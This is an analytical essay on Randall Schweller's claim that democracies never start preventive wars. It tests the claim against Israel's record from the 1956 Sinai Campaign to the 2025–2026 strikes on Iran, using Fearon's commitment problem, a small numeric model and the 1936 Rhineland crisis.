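# Whether Democracies Wage Preventive War, and Israel as a Test of the Claim

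## What preventive war is, and what would count against the claim

A preventive war is one that a state begins mainly to stop an adversary from becoming stronger, when no attack by that adversary is imminent. Historians have found the reasoning behind it, that it is better to fight now than later, in decisions for war going back to ancient Greece. Political scientists have asked which kinds of government act on that reasoning. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), the political scientist Randall Schweller wrote that leaders of declining authoritarian states had tended to choose preventive war, but that "no democracy has ever initiated such a war." He wrote that democracies with a rising rival had instead accommodated it, found allies or built up their own forces.

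Israel is the hard case because its governments answer to voters in competitive elections, yet they have repeatedly attacked other states to keep them from growing stronger. The most recent election, in October 2026, left no bloc with a majority in the 120-seat parliament (Ettinger, *Israel's election results are in*, 2026). Four weeks later, Benjamin Netanyahu and Gadi Eisenkot were still competing to form a government (The Jerusalem Post, *Israel Election 2026 Live Updates*, 2026). An essay in Quillette (2026) separates Israel's strikes on nuclear programmes in 1981, 2007 and 2025 from three larger wars that Israel planned in advance, the earliest being the 1956 invasion of Egypt. Whether any of these attacks refutes Schweller depends on what counts as a preventive war and how broadly one reads his claim.

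### Prevention, preemption and limited strikes

The political scientist Jack Levy (2011), in *Preventive War*, describes prevention as a strategy of using force to keep the balance of power from shifting toward a rival state. A government that sees a rival rising expects to bargain from a weaker position later, to face growing demands, and perhaps to fight anyway on worse terms. The specific dispute between the two states is secondary. The classic example is Sparta's war against Athens, which Silverstone (2003), in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*, takes from Thucydides. Sparta went to war because it feared Athens's growing power.

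Levy thinks a limited shift in power can be enough to motivate preventive war if it carries the rival across an important threshold, above all the nuclear one. The rival does not have to overtake the other state. The shift may also come suddenly, from an arms purchase, a new railway or a technological breakthrough.

Preemption means striking first in the belief that the adversary is about to attack. The preemptor would often prefer no war but thinks one is coming within days and wants the advantage of the first blow. A state acting preventively does want the war, at least in the short term, because it expects a worse one later. Schweller distinguished the two by time, with preemption involving an immediate threat and a very short interval for decision, and prevention involving long-term forecasting. The usual example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt's airfields in 1967. Silverstone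 classifies it that way, as does Levy in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), but the classification depends on the evidence about what Israeli leaders believed that week.

A preventive strike has the same motive as a preventive war but is limited, usually to a weapons facility, and does not amount to a war. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is the standard example. Israel feared how the balance of power would change once Iraq had nuclear weapons, although Iraq was not about to attack.

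Leaders' own labels are a poor guide to whether a war is preventive, because "preemptive" sounds better. The Bush administration called its plans against Iraq "preemptive", and Silverstone objected at the time that the correct term was "preventive". TRT World's *From Iraq to Iran, why does the US 'preemptive' strike doctrine sound hollow again?* reports that Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, also spoke of a "preemptive strike" when Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2026. According to the Noon Post, the political scientist Stacie Goddard thinks the attacks Israeli leaders call preemptive often look more like preventive wars.

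Knowing who fired first also doesn't settle much about whether a war was preventive. Some governments that want a preventive war prefer to provoke the other side into starting it, to avoid blame. Levy's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders wanted to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Schweller's sentence is about *initiating* wars, so a democracy could provoke its opponent into starting a preventive war without contradicting it.

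### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, and both know this before they fight, so there ought to be some settlement that each would prefer to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, objected that most accounts of preventive war don't address why states fail to reach one. A rising state doesn't want to be attacked while it is still weak, so one would expect it to offer its rival concessions.

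The rising state can make concessions today, but it cannot credibly promise to stay moderate once it is stronger. It could then reopen the terms, and no higher authority could hold it to its word. If the declining state's coming loss of strength is large compared with the damage from fighting now, no concession available today makes up for that loss, and the declining state does better to attack. Because of this commitment problem, a bargain that both states would prefer to war may fail.

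In Fearon's account, a preventive war can start even when each side understands the other's aims and strength perfectly well. The declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" later on, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In his example from 1914, Russian leaders might have been glad to promise Austria-Hungary restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack. But with a larger army a few years later, Russia would have pushed harder anyway and Austria would have had to accept it, so the promise was hardly worth proposing. Fearon thinks this logic made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but not that it produced the First World War by itself.

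In principle, a rising state can avert a preventive war by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon reads the old European practice of territorial "compensation" as such an arrangement. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power, and Levy adds that a fast shift leaves the declining state little time to arm, find allies or reach an agreement.

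Powell also describes a cause of war that is easy to confuse with prevention. Even when the balance of power is not shifting, a state may attack because guarding against an enemy forever costs more than trying to remove the threat once. This motive could apply to Israel, where military spending averaged 49.8% of the national budget from 1966 to 1975, according to a figure Schweller cites in a note.

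Fearon treats each state as a single rational actor, regardless of how it is governed. In Fearon's terms, Schweller's claim is that democracies face the same pressure as other states but respond differently, because their citizens will not bear the burdens of a preventive war or accept it morally.

### A motive, which may be one cause among several

Levy has long been uneasy about the phrase "preventive war" because it combines a cause and its effect in one term. If the preventive motive must be enough to cause the war by itself, Levy can think of no historical case that qualifies. If the motive only has to be necessary, the label misleads wherever other causes were necessary too. His example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956. Israeli leaders feared the arms that Egypt had bought from Czechoslovakia, but Bass writes in *A Surprise Out of Zion?* that they were also determined to overthrow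 Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Levy therefore prefers to speak of a preventive motive or strategy, and when he does call an event a "preventive war", he means a war whose *primary* cause was that motive. This definition is workable, though it leaves room for argument about every case.

The definition has to be applied as strictly to dictatorships as to democracies. On the most demanding definition, no democracy has ever fought a preventive war, but neither did Sparta or Imperial Germany, so Schweller's contrast disappears. Someone who excludes Israel in 1956 because its motives were mixed, but counts Germany in 1914, has settled the matter by choice of definition. A loose definition makes the claim too easy to refute. Levy cites one by Jonathan Renshon that covers any action to forestall a grave threat to national security, including a loss of prestige. Many wars would meet that definition,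 including some fought by democracies, so the claim would be false, but we would learn little about power shifts.

The useful evidence is therefore what leaders said to one another before they decided. Levy warned in 1987 that a government with plainly aggressive aims may present its war as preventive to foreign and domestic audiences. Historians can check the speeches from 1956 against diaries and minutes. They mostly cannot yet do this for the wars of 2025 and 2026, so judgments about motive in those wars deserve less confidence.

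### Three versions of the claim

A single clear case would refute the absolute claim that democracies never start preventive wars. Levy thinks the claim is too strong, but scholars who share his view disagree about which war refutes it. In February 2003, Silverstone expected the coming invasion of Iraq to be the first preventive war by a democracy, so he did not count Israel's 1956 Sinai Campaign as one.

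The narrower, great-power claim is that no democratic great power starts a preventive war against a challenger of comparable strength. There is a good argument that Schweller meant this version. The sentence in his abstract does not state this limit, but the sentences around it concern "a declining dominant power", and the passage that Silverstone quotes from the body of the article refers to "every preventive war launched by a Great Power". Schweller also says in a note that democratic opinion and institutions work against preventive war on strong opponents but not on weak ones. A democratic great power that attacked a near-equal to stop its rise would refute this version. Israel is not a great power, so its wars cannot refute the claim, though as a leading military power in its region it can at most offer an analogy. Narrowing the claim also weakens the evidence for it, because few democratic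 great powers have ever faced such a challenger, so there have been few opportunities for such a war.

The probabilistic claim is that democracies start preventive wars less readily than other states do. Levy calls it "certainly plausible" and in need of testing. No single war or country can refute it. Refuting it would require showing that, when states feared a power shift, democracies attacked at least as often as other governments did. The comparison would have to include cases where states did not attack, such as the American decisions not to strike the Soviet and then the Chinese nuclear programmes. It would also have to measure the fear, which is difficult because the standard indicators of national power measure armies and economies but not the sudden jump that an arms deal or a reactor can bring. Israel's record adds to the number of preventive attacks by democracies, but its decisions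 are not independent of one another, because the same small state made all of them, with much the same enemies and doctrine.

### Four questions for each case

1. Was a feared power shift the main motive?
2. Did the fighting reach the war threshold?
3. Who had to consent, and did anyone restrain the leaders?
4. How strong was the target?

Motive distinguishes preventive war from preemption, conquest and other kinds of war. The threshold for war comes from the Correlates of War project, an academic database of armed conflicts, which counts a conflict as a war once it reaches 1,000 battle deaths. Schweller adopted this rule, under which the project had identified 118 international wars between 1816 and 1980, 67 of them between states. The rule sensibly excludes border skirmishes, but it also excludes an air raid on a reactor. The death toll depends partly on how the other side responds. Levy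 points out that a limited strike can escalate to all-out war if the target answers with force, and that the attacker presumably takes this into account beforehand. If a government bombs a reactor and the target does not retaliate, the data omit the case even though the government risked a preventive war.

Consent matters because Schweller offered a pattern and also an explanation for it, that voters and legislatures hold democracies back. If a prime minister and a few colleagues plan an attack in secret and the country learns of it from the radio, the attack counts against the absolute claim that democracies never wage preventive war, but the public had no chance to stop it. An attack that parliament and the public had debated for months and then approved would do more damage to the theory.

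The target's strength determines whether a case is relevant to the great-power claim. An attack on a much weaker state is compatible with what Schweller wrote about weak opponents. It may also be a doubtful example of prevention. Levy observed in 1987 that a state with an enormous advantage over a weak but growing rival faces no immediate threat to its position.

### The Israeli cases

- 29 October 1956: Israel attacks Egyptian forces in the Sinai, and, as Golani (2010), in *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7*, recounts, the British and French air forces join in.
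- June 1967: Israel destroys much of Egypt's air force on the ground and opens the Six-Day War.
- June 1981: Israeli aircraft bomb the Osirak reactor in Iraq.
- June 1982: Israel invades Lebanon, one of the wars of choice in Katz's *When Democracies Choose War* (2017).
- September 2007: Israeli aircraft destroy a reactor at Al Kibar in Syria.
- 2010 to 2012: Israeli leaders consider attacking Iran's nuclear facilities and do not do it.
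- 13 June 2025: Israel attacks nuclear sites, scientists and commanders in Iran, as Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* describes.
- 28 February 2026: the United States and Israel begin a war on Iran, by the dating in Small Wars Journal (2026).

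## The argument that democracies do not start preventive wars

Schweller systematized a claim that American officials and scholars had been making for half a century. Silverstone traces the idea to the decade before the United States entered the Second World War. Former secretary of state Cordell Hull, looking back on Franklin Roosevelt's preparations for war with Germany and Japan, said, "Democracies do not engage in preventive attacks except with great difficulty." The historian Alfred Vagts called preventive war "taboo" for democracies. He thought the case for it had historically been "basically aristocratic", made by noblemen to one another in secret councils and seldom in public.

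The diplomat George Kennan also thought that a democracy could not fight a preventive war, because it would require secrecy and quick decisions, and the American separation of powers involves too many people in the decision. That reason applies mainly to the United States, since a prime minister who controls a cabinet can keep a secret much more easily than a president who needs Congress.

The strategist Bernard Brodie based his version of the argument on the public mood. In a 1959 passage quoted by Levy, he wrote that Americans support bold action only out of "great anger or great fright", and that a sudden rise in an enemy's capability would not frighten them enough. Brodie was writing only about Americans, and Hull had referred only to "difficulty". Schweller went further and claimed that no democracy has ever started a preventive war.

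### From voters to restraint

Schweller's argument, as Silverstone sets it out, begins with public opinion. Immanuel Kant observed that citizens are reluctant to go to any war because they supply the conscripts and the taxes, and some of them die. Schweller thinks this reluctance is especially strong when the enemy has done nothing yet, because the public would be accepting certain losses now to avoid losses that are only predicted.

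Elected leaders know that the public is reluctant to start a preventive war. A prime minister who starts one takes the political risk immediately. If the war succeeds, the disaster it was meant to avert never happens, so the prime minister cannot prove that it would have, and voters have little reason to be grateful. Legislators who share the public's reluctance may also be able to stop the executive from going to war, depending on the constitution.

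A democracy's army may also be unsuited to preventive war. Schweller, citing the political scientist Barry Posen, argues that such a war requires an offensive military doctrine. A country that has organised its forces to absorb an attack can't easily use them to start a war.

In the last, moral step of the argument, Schweller holds that a democracy's policies must in the end conform to its society's values, and that citizens brought up on individual liberty are "naturally repulsed by the unethical and immoral aspects of preventive war". They are repelled by killing soldiers, and in the nuclear age perhaps millions of civilians, on the mere assumption that future safety requires it. Schweller quotes in a note the political theorist Hans Morgenthau, who had called preventive war "abhorrent to democratic public opinion". But Schweller acknowledges in another note that the classic doctrine of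 just war included preventive war, so the moral objection is not as old or as universal as it may sound.

Silverstone objects that the argument from costs doesn't single out preventive war, since every war kills people and costs money. This seems a little too quick. Unlike a war of defence, a preventive war answers no provocation and has a benefit that can't be proved, so it is harder to win support for. Still, any leader who has to decide under uncertainty faces these difficulties, elected or not. The Prussian chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who didn't answer to voters, rejected preventive war on the ground that he could not "look into Providence's cards". Some of the restraint that Schweller attributes to democracy may therefore be ordinary prudence.

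The moral step is the more distinctive one, and in 2003 Silverstone found very little systematic evidence for it in any democratic society. When he looked for it in the United States, he found that most people endorsed a general principle against preventive war, but many set it aside when considering a particular threat, according to the Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War*.

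### What a declining state does instead

In Schweller's model, the regime of the declining leading state determines whether preventive war is likely at all. If that state is a democracy, the challenger's regime determines whether it instead accommodates the challenger, forms a defensive alliance or builds up its own forces (internal balancing).

Accommodation makes the most sense when the challenger is also a democracy. Schweller draws on research that found almost no wars between democracies, and on the political scientist Michael Doyle's account of why liberal states leave one another alone. A democracy that trusts its rival's institutions has less to fear from the rival's growth. The standard example is Britain, which let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century. When the challenger is authoritarian, the democracy fears it but will not attack, so its remaining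 options are alliances and rearmament.

| Declining state | Rising challenger | Response that fits the model |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Democracy | Accommodation |
| Democracy | Authoritarian state | Defensive alliance or internal balancing |
| Authoritarian state | Either kind | Preventive war |

The bottom row describes only a tendency. Schweller notes that authoritarian states don't always attack a rising rival, and gives the example of France in 1866, which stayed out of the war between Prussia and Austria over who would lead Germany. The theory therefore allows exceptions for authoritarian states but none for democracies, so a single preventive war by a democracy would contradict it.

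Schweller adds legal rights and economic freedom to the usual political criteria for democracy, and reports that the additions did not change how he classified any case. He excludes imperialism because, he argues, relations between an imperial power and its periphery differ from relations between states. He bases the limit to strong opponents on the economist Anthony Downs's theory of democracy.

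By exempting weak opponents, Schweller in effect relies on citizens' objection to their own country's losses in lives and money, and drops the moral objection, at least for small wars. Citizens who object to killing people on the basis of a forecast should object at least as much when the victims are weak, but those who worry about their own losses should object much less to a war that would bring few. A government that believes it can win quickly and with few casualties would then feel little of the restraint he describes.

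The pattern may have another explanation. Levy points out that a state has less reason to attack when it has other ways to secure itself, such as finding allies or buying arms. Britain and the United States, the declining democracies most often discussed in this literature, were rich countries with water around them and many potential allies. They may have chosen alliances and rearmament because those options were available, rather than because they were democracies. A case in which a democracy faced a rising enemy and had no potential allies would help separate the two explanations.

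### The Rhineland in March 1936

Schweller tested his model partly on Germany's remilitarisation of the Rhineland, which people usually cite as the great missed opportunity for preventive war. The Versailles Treaty had barred Germany from keeping troops west of the Rhine or within fifty kilometres east of it. France had wanted this zone as a buffer. On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent a relatively small force into it, and Britain and France only protested. Winston Churchill later called the Second World War "The Unnecessary War" and, as New America's *Remembering the Rhineland* (2016) recounts, thought that no war had ever been easier to stop.

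On its face the case fits Schweller well. Two democratic great powers faced a rising dictatorship and had, in many people's view, an easy chance to check it. They also had a better pretext than most governments contemplating preventive war, since Germany was openly breaking a treaty. Schweller's notes include testimony about the political climate. Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, told the House of Commons that if he had gone to the country in 1935 calling for rearmament, nothing would have made his defeat more certain. Rearmament was a much milder step than war. Anthony Eden, then foreign secretary, accepted in his memoirs that Hitler should have been stopped at his first breach, by force if need be, but he remembered "literally nobody" in Britain who would have done it. Even the keenest advocates of action wanted to go through the League of Nations, whose Council, Eden thought,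 would not have endorsed force. In France a run of scandals had discredited parliament, and Pierre Laval had recently resigned after a public outcry over his plan to appease Italy with Ethiopian territory.

Historians disagree about whether Britain and France had a chance to defeat Germany easily. Schweller cites Stephen Schuker, who argues that by 1936 Germany was already far stronger than both countries combined, and that the last real opportunities had come in the first half of the decade. Schweller also cites Williamson Murray, who thinks the Allies could have beaten Germany as late as 1938. If Schuker is right, any government would have hesitated, so democracy is not needed to explain why Britain and France did.

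British leaders' beliefs about the balance of power matter more here than the actual balance. In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, Ripsman and Levy (2008) use those beliefs to explain appeasement in a way that does not depend on voters. They argue that British leaders understood the Nazi menace and did not expect appeasement to prevent an eventual war. The leaders thought the balance had already tipped toward Germany by the time of the Rhineland crisis and that British rearmament would tip it back by the end of the decade, so they tried to delay war. Levy calls this expectation that the shift would be temporary the critical factor behind appeasement. On this view, the logic of preventive war favored waiting, because it recommends fighting now only if you expect to be weaker later, and Britain expected to be stronger.

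Silverstone gives a different reason. In Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), he says the documents show that British leaders believed an attack would guarantee another great war. Summarising Silverstone's research on the crisis, published as *The Legacy of Coercive Peace Building* (2012), Levy describes a fear that even a successful attack would leave an unstable order that Germans regarded as illegitimate. Silverstone generalises this into a warning he calls the preventive war paradox, in which the attacker wins the battle but creates a more hostile and vengeful enemy than the one it feared.

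These two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. Ripsman and Levy have British leaders expecting war with Hitler and waiting for better odds. Silverstone says that in 1936 there was "no clarity on what Adolf Hitler was going to do", and that a consensus for confronting Germany formed only in late 1938. Perhaps different ministers believed different things. But both accounts explain British restraint mainly through strategy, and a king or a general could have reasoned the same way. Silverstone's account leaves some room for Schweller's argument because, by Levy's summary, Silverstone also thinks that British and French leaders worried about the war's legitimacy at home and about keeping their countries united behind it. Levy considers this point important but thinks it needs more evidence.

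According to Silverstone, the French government was willing to push the Germans back across the Rhine if Britain gave it at least political support, but Britain refused. If so, a democratic great power was prepared to use force against a near-equal, and an ally stopped it. The French offer is weaker evidence than an attack would have been, because a government that makes action conditional on another's support may be looking for a way out. Still, the Rhineland is a poor example for the view that democratic publics rule out preventive wars.

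### Israel in Schweller's notes

Schweller knew about the Israeli cases. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* has nine consecutive notes on Israel near the end. They cite Michael Brecher's study of the decisions behind the 1956 campaign and a short discussion of the Osirak raid in a book on Menachem Begin's foreign policy. For what Schweller calls "the preventive aspects of the Lebanon War", they cite a chapter of the same book and a book by Yehoshafat Harkabi. Schweller also mentions that the Israelites under King David fought two preventive wars, first against the Philistines and then against Damascus.

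Schweller's article contains the sentence about "no democracy" but also mentions three Israeli attacks that were partly preventive. There are several ways to reconcile the two. Israel is not a great power, and Schweller was writing about the decline of dominant powers. Osirak was a single air raid and falls far below his threshold for war. Lebanon was much more than a raid, but a government can start a war with preventive aspects mainly for other reasons. Some of the targets were also weak, so the limit taken from Downs would apply.

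Each of these qualifications is defensible, but together they make the claim much narrower than its most quoted sentence suggests. Someone who reads only the abstract would expect Israel never to have waged a preventive war, but Schweller evidently did not believe this.

The remaining notes on Israel concern its military doctrine and the weight of its defence spending. The next note refers to work on how the international system shapes a country's domestic politics. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that Schweller thought Israel's surroundings had made it an unusual democracy. That view would be reasonable, because where most families already serve in the army and pay heavily for it, a preventive war adds less to their burden, and waiting is also expensive.

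If severe danger loosens the restraint on democracies, however, the theory is weaker. Democracies would then avoid preventive war mainly when they are fairly safe, and fairly safe states have less reason to fight one.

### A two-period illustration

A small model similar to Fearon's and Powell's helps show what effect each part of Schweller's argument would need to have for the argument to work. The numbers are invented for illustration.

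Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war with probability p1 in the first period and a lower probability, p2, in the second. Fighting reduces its payoff by c, and it gives the second period a weight of d, between 0 (it doesn't care about the future) and 1 (it cares about the future as much as the present).

If the declining state attacks now and wins, it holds everything in both periods, so attacking is worth p1(1 + d) − c.

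If it waits, the most it can hope for today is the whole prize, because the rising state, anxious not to be attacked while it is weak, might concede everything. Tomorrow the rising state is strong and will offer only enough to make the other side indifferent between accepting and fighting, which is p2 − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d(p2 − c). The declining state attacks if

p1(1 + d) − c > 1 + d(p2 − c).

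The inequality expresses the commitment problem in numbers. Its right-hand side includes the most generous offer possible today, so when the inequality holds, no concession available today can prevent the war.

With p1 = 0.8, p2 = 0.2 and c = 0.05, a leader who cares about the future almost as much as the present (d = 0.9) gets 1.47 from attacking and 1.135 from waiting, and so attacks. A leader who looks only to the next election (d = 0.2) gets 0.91 from attacking and 1.03 from waiting, and so waits. Both face the same enemy and the same odds, but at these values a leader attacks only if d is above about 0.38.

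| Situation (c = 0.05 throughout) | p1 | p2 | d | Attack now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient leader | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | **1.47** | 1.135 |
| Leader looking to the next election | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.91 | **1.03** |
| The same short view, weaker target | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.2 | **1.09** | 1.06 |
| A state that expects to recover | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.71 | **1.495** |

In the row with the weaker target, the declining state's chances of winning fall by 0.6, as before, but victory today is nearly certain. Even the short-sighted leader now slightly prefers to attack, because an impatient government that avoids gambles will still take a near-certain win. The arithmetic thus yields Schweller's limit about weak opponents without any assumption about morality.

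The last row is roughly Britain's position in 1936 as Ripsman and Levy describe it. When a state expects better odds later, waiting is preferable at every value of d, so we can't infer from British restraint in that crisis whether democracy played any part in it.

The model can include moral revulsion as an added penalty for attacking now but not for settling later. For the patient leader in the top row, peace becomes the better choice only if the total cost of attacking rises from 0.05 to more than 0.385, nearly eight times as much. Voters might be angry enough to raise it that far, but a leader who can persuade the public that the threat is real, or who can act before the public knows, may avoid most of the penalty.

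### Time horizons and the word "never"

Much in the model depends on d, and Levy has given the clearest account of why d might be lower in a democracy. A leader who fights now suffers the political damage from the war, while the harm from delay falls on whoever is in office when the rival has grown strong. There is also good evidence that democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose power after losing a war. Brodie, writing again in 1973, thought that gambling at "unlimited stakes" for a speculative long-term gain was very uncharacteristic of politicians.

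Levy doesn't think this settles the matter. Letting a rival grow is also a gamble, since nobody knows how far it will rise or what it will want, and psychologists have found that people facing a loss tend to take risks they would refuse if they stood to gain. People also discount future losses less than future gains, so the leaders of a declining state may care more about the future than Brodie supposed. Levy adds that crises encourage risk-taking too, because leaders often conclude that all their options are bad, which makes a bad option with some chance of success look better. He cites Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as an example of such a desperate gamble. Japan was not a democracy, but these psychological tendencies are not specific to dictators.

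Authoritarian rulers may also have short time horizons, for example when they fear a coup next month, though a ruler who expects to govern for thirty years has a long one. Regimes therefore differ in patience only on average, if at all. Levy notes that public attitudes toward preventive war in the United States have changed over time, which should not have happened if they simply resulted from having elections.

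This is why Levy, with Schweller's emphasis on opponents of comparable strength in mind, finds the claim that democracies never fight preventive wars "too strong". Voters make starting a war politically riskier for leaders, elections may lead them to focus on the short term, and a legislature might stop them. These mechanisms are plausible, but they don't rule out an attack when leaders expect a large shift in power and the odds today are good. Schweller's reasoning therefore supports only the claim that democracies are less likely to fight preventive wars, which Levy finds plausible. Levy's evidence against the absolute claim comes from his study with Joseph Gochal of Israel's decision to attack Egypt in 1956, when Israeli leaders believed that another war was coming anyway and had failed to get arms from France or the United States to match Egypt's.

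## The Sinai Campaign of 1956

Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October 1956, thirteen months after Egypt announced that it was buying arms from the Soviet bloc. Some Israeli leaders had wanted to attack almost from the day of the announcement, but Israel held back for a year before going to war over the same feared shift in power. Researchers can therefore use the case to ask what changed between Israel's initial refusal and its decision to attack.

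Egypt and Israel had signed an armistice in 1949 but had not made peace. Egypt kept Israeli ships out of the Suez Canal and blockaded the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. Raiders crossed into Israel from the Gaza Strip, which Egypt controlled, and the Israeli army struck back across the armistice line.

Golani recounts that Israel's leaders disagreed about what this would lead to. Moshe Sharett became prime minister when David Ben-Gurion, the country's founding leader, retired in late 1953. Sharett thought the Arab states would eventually accept Israel if it stayed strong and didn't start fights. Moshe Dayan, the army's chief of staff, thought Israel was losing the deterrence it had won in the war of 1948. He wanted a "second round" at once, preferably against Egypt, the strongest enemy. Ben-Gurion returned as defence minister in February 1955 and as prime minister that November,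 while Sharett stayed on as foreign minister. Ben-Gurion agreed with Dayan that another war had to come, but thought it much riskier than Dayan did.

### The Czech arms deal

Egypt signed the arms deal in Prague on 12 September 1955, and its leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced it on 27 September. *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts* (Fuerst 2010) gives the usual estimates, taken from Levy and Gochal: 100 to 150 MiG fighters, 50 to 70 bombers, 400 to 500 armoured vehicles, around 600 artillery pieces, two destroyers and two to six submarines. Some of these figures may be too high. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Laron 2007) reports that the final list in the Czechoslovak records included torpedo boats but no submarines or heavy tanks.

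Ben-Gurion thought the Egyptian army would need six to eight months to absorb the weapons. On 1 December he told a staff meeting that Egypt would attack in the early summer of 1956.

Nasser's reasons for the deal seem to have been largely defensive. Laron uses Soviet records to date the serious negotiations to April 1955, after an Israeli raid on Gaza in February had killed more than thirty Egyptian soldiers. Nasser told the Soviet ambassador that he feared more such attacks. He also feared that Britain and the United States were trying to isolate him through the Baghdad Pact, their anti-Soviet alliance in the region. Israeli scholars have dated the deal to mid-February, before the Gaza raid, and rejected any connection between the two. If Laron is right, Israel helped cause the power shift it then feared.

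Even if Nasser only wanted to defend Egypt in 1955, he could not have credibly promised to stay moderate once the bombers were in service, and a stronger Egypt could have pressed its claim to the Negev desert. Oren recounts in *The Second War of Independence* that Egyptian diplomats had repeatedly demanded the whole Negev, 62% of Israel's territory, as a condition for ending the conflict. A secret Anglo-American plan, called Alpha, would have given Egypt large parts of it in return for less than full peace. Israel therefore had reason to fear both an invasion and the settlement it might later have to accept. Fearon puts the second fear at the centre of preventive war.

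### The year of refusals

Ben-Gurion's first recorded response to the deal was that he would favor bombing the MiGs if Egypt really got them. On 23 October 1955 he told Dayan to prepare Operation Omer, a march down the Sinai coast to break the Tiran blockade, combined with an air attack on Egypt's jets. He wanted to carry it out before the Egyptian army could absorb its new weapons. Isser Harel, who headed the intelligence agency Mossad, argued that Israel must break that army "before it has time to use the arms". These men were talking to one another, not to voters or foreign governments, so their words are good evidence of a preventive motive.

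*A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* (Reiter 2010) credits the cabinet with stopping proposals to use force. Sharett had already refused Ben-Gurion's proposal to seize the Gaza Strip in March 1955. After the arms deal, the cabinet rejected the plan to open the straits by force, and in January 1956 opposition among the ministers blocked Ben-Gurion's proposal for a preventive attack on Sinai. That month Ben-Gurion told the Knesset, Israel's parliament, that keeping the peace was preferable even to victory in war.

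This looks like the democratic restraint Schweller describes, but other accounts give the ministers less credit. According to Fuerst, Ben-Gurion gave up the plan partly because of Sharett and partly because he had considered the consequences more carefully. The world would brand Israel the aggressor, and Britain might intervene on Egypt's side. Syria had just signed a defence pact with Egypt. Above all, Israel could not adequately defend its cities against bombers. Golani goes further, writing that Ben-Gurion himself told the government there would be no action likely to lead to war until Israel had its own arms deal, and that Sharett took the blame for the inaction.

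Sharett's opposition probably had some effect because Ben-Gurion was already undecided. The reasons for restraint in these accounts concern casualties, allies and reputation, and none resembles the moral revulsion that Schweller attributes to democratic citizens. An unelected government in the same position would have had most of the same reasons.

Ben-Gurion and Dayan also tried to provoke Egypt into striking first, but gave up in December 1955. If Egypt had done so, Israel would not have initiated the war in Schweller's sense.

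### French arms and Sharett's removal

Sharett's alternative was to match Egypt's purchases. The United States and Britain mostly refused to sell because they did not want to push the Arab states toward Moscow. France was more willing because it believed Nasser was behind the revolt against French rule in Algeria. It delivered 24 Mystère jet fighters in the spring of 1956. On 26 June, at Vermars near Paris, Dayan and Shimon Peres, the director-general of the Defence Ministry, signed a secret agreement for another 72 fighters and 200 light tanks. In exchange, Israel promised intelligence and, if needed, direct military action against Egyptian targets.

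Sharett, whom Golani calls the main obstacle to Dayan's approach, lost the Foreign Ministry in the same month. The prime minister's break with him changed the balance in the cabinet, which had refused to attack but later agreed to. No election took place between the two decisions. Voters had chosen their parliament in July 1955, before the arms deal.

France was supplying Israel with arms by the summer of 1956, which complicates the preventive explanation because Levy counts Israel's failure to get arms among its reasons for attacking. But according to Fuerst, Israeli defence circles thought the purchase was barely enough, and a comparison of arsenals that September still put Egypt well ahead, especially in the air. Egypt was also negotiating a second purchase of Soviet arms, which Western intelligence valued at 250 million dollars. Israel had to pay its suppliers in cash or with very little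 credit, and its leaders doubted they could keep up.

So Israel's leaders had some reason to expect that their country would fall behind again. But Israel was less vulnerable than it had been the previous autumn, and the weapons that made it safer also improved its chances if it attacked.

### Sèvres and the late vote

The first French shipment under the Vermars agreement arrived on 24 July 1956. Two days later Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company, and Britain and France began planning to retake the canal. By October they had forces but no pretext for using them. On 14 October a French general, Maurice Challe, suggested one to the British prime minister, Anthony Eden. Israel would attack in the Sinai, and Britain and France would step in to "protect" the canal.

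*The Protocol of Sèvres, 1956* (Shlaim 1997) reconstructs the secret meeting near Paris, from 22 to 24 October, that turned this into a plan. Ben-Gurion, Dayan and Peres met French ministers and, for part of the time, the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd. Ben-Gurion opened with a scheme he called "fantastic", in which Iraq and Israel would divide Jordan, Israel would expand into Lebanon as far as the Litani River and control the Straits of Tiran, and a pro-Western government would replace Nasser. The French listened politely and returned the discussion to Egypt.

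Ben-Gurion objected to the British version of the plan for the same reasons that had held him back a year earlier. Israel would look like the aggressor, and Egyptian bombers might reach Tel Aviv before the Royal Air Force destroyed them. Dayan proposed a compromise in which Israel would begin with a small landing near the canal, Britain and France would issue an ultimatum that Egypt was bound to reject, and British bombing would follow about a day and a half after the landing. France also promised to station fighters in Israel and warships in Israeli ports. If Britain failed to act, Israel could describe the operation as a large reprisal raid.

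Ben-Gurion signed the protocol on 24 October. According to his later account to the Knesset, reproduced in COJS's *March 5, 1957 The Suez Canal War*, he submitted the plan to his government on the morning of the 28th. The cabinet approved it, and Israeli paratroopers landed in the Sinai the next day. By the time the ministers voted, their prime minister had already agreed with two foreign powers to start the war.

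Ben-Gurion said more than once that even members of his cabinet learned of the campaign only two days in advance. JTA's *Ben Gurion Challenged by Cabinet Members on Sinai Campaign Issue* reports that two ministers, Moshe Carmel and Israel Bar Yehuda, publicly contradicted him, saying he had told them 35 days in advance. Carmel and Ben-Gurion repeated their conflicting accounts in parliament. If Carmel was right, Ben-Gurion was already confiding in selected ministers a month before Sèvres.

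### Was the power shift the main motive?

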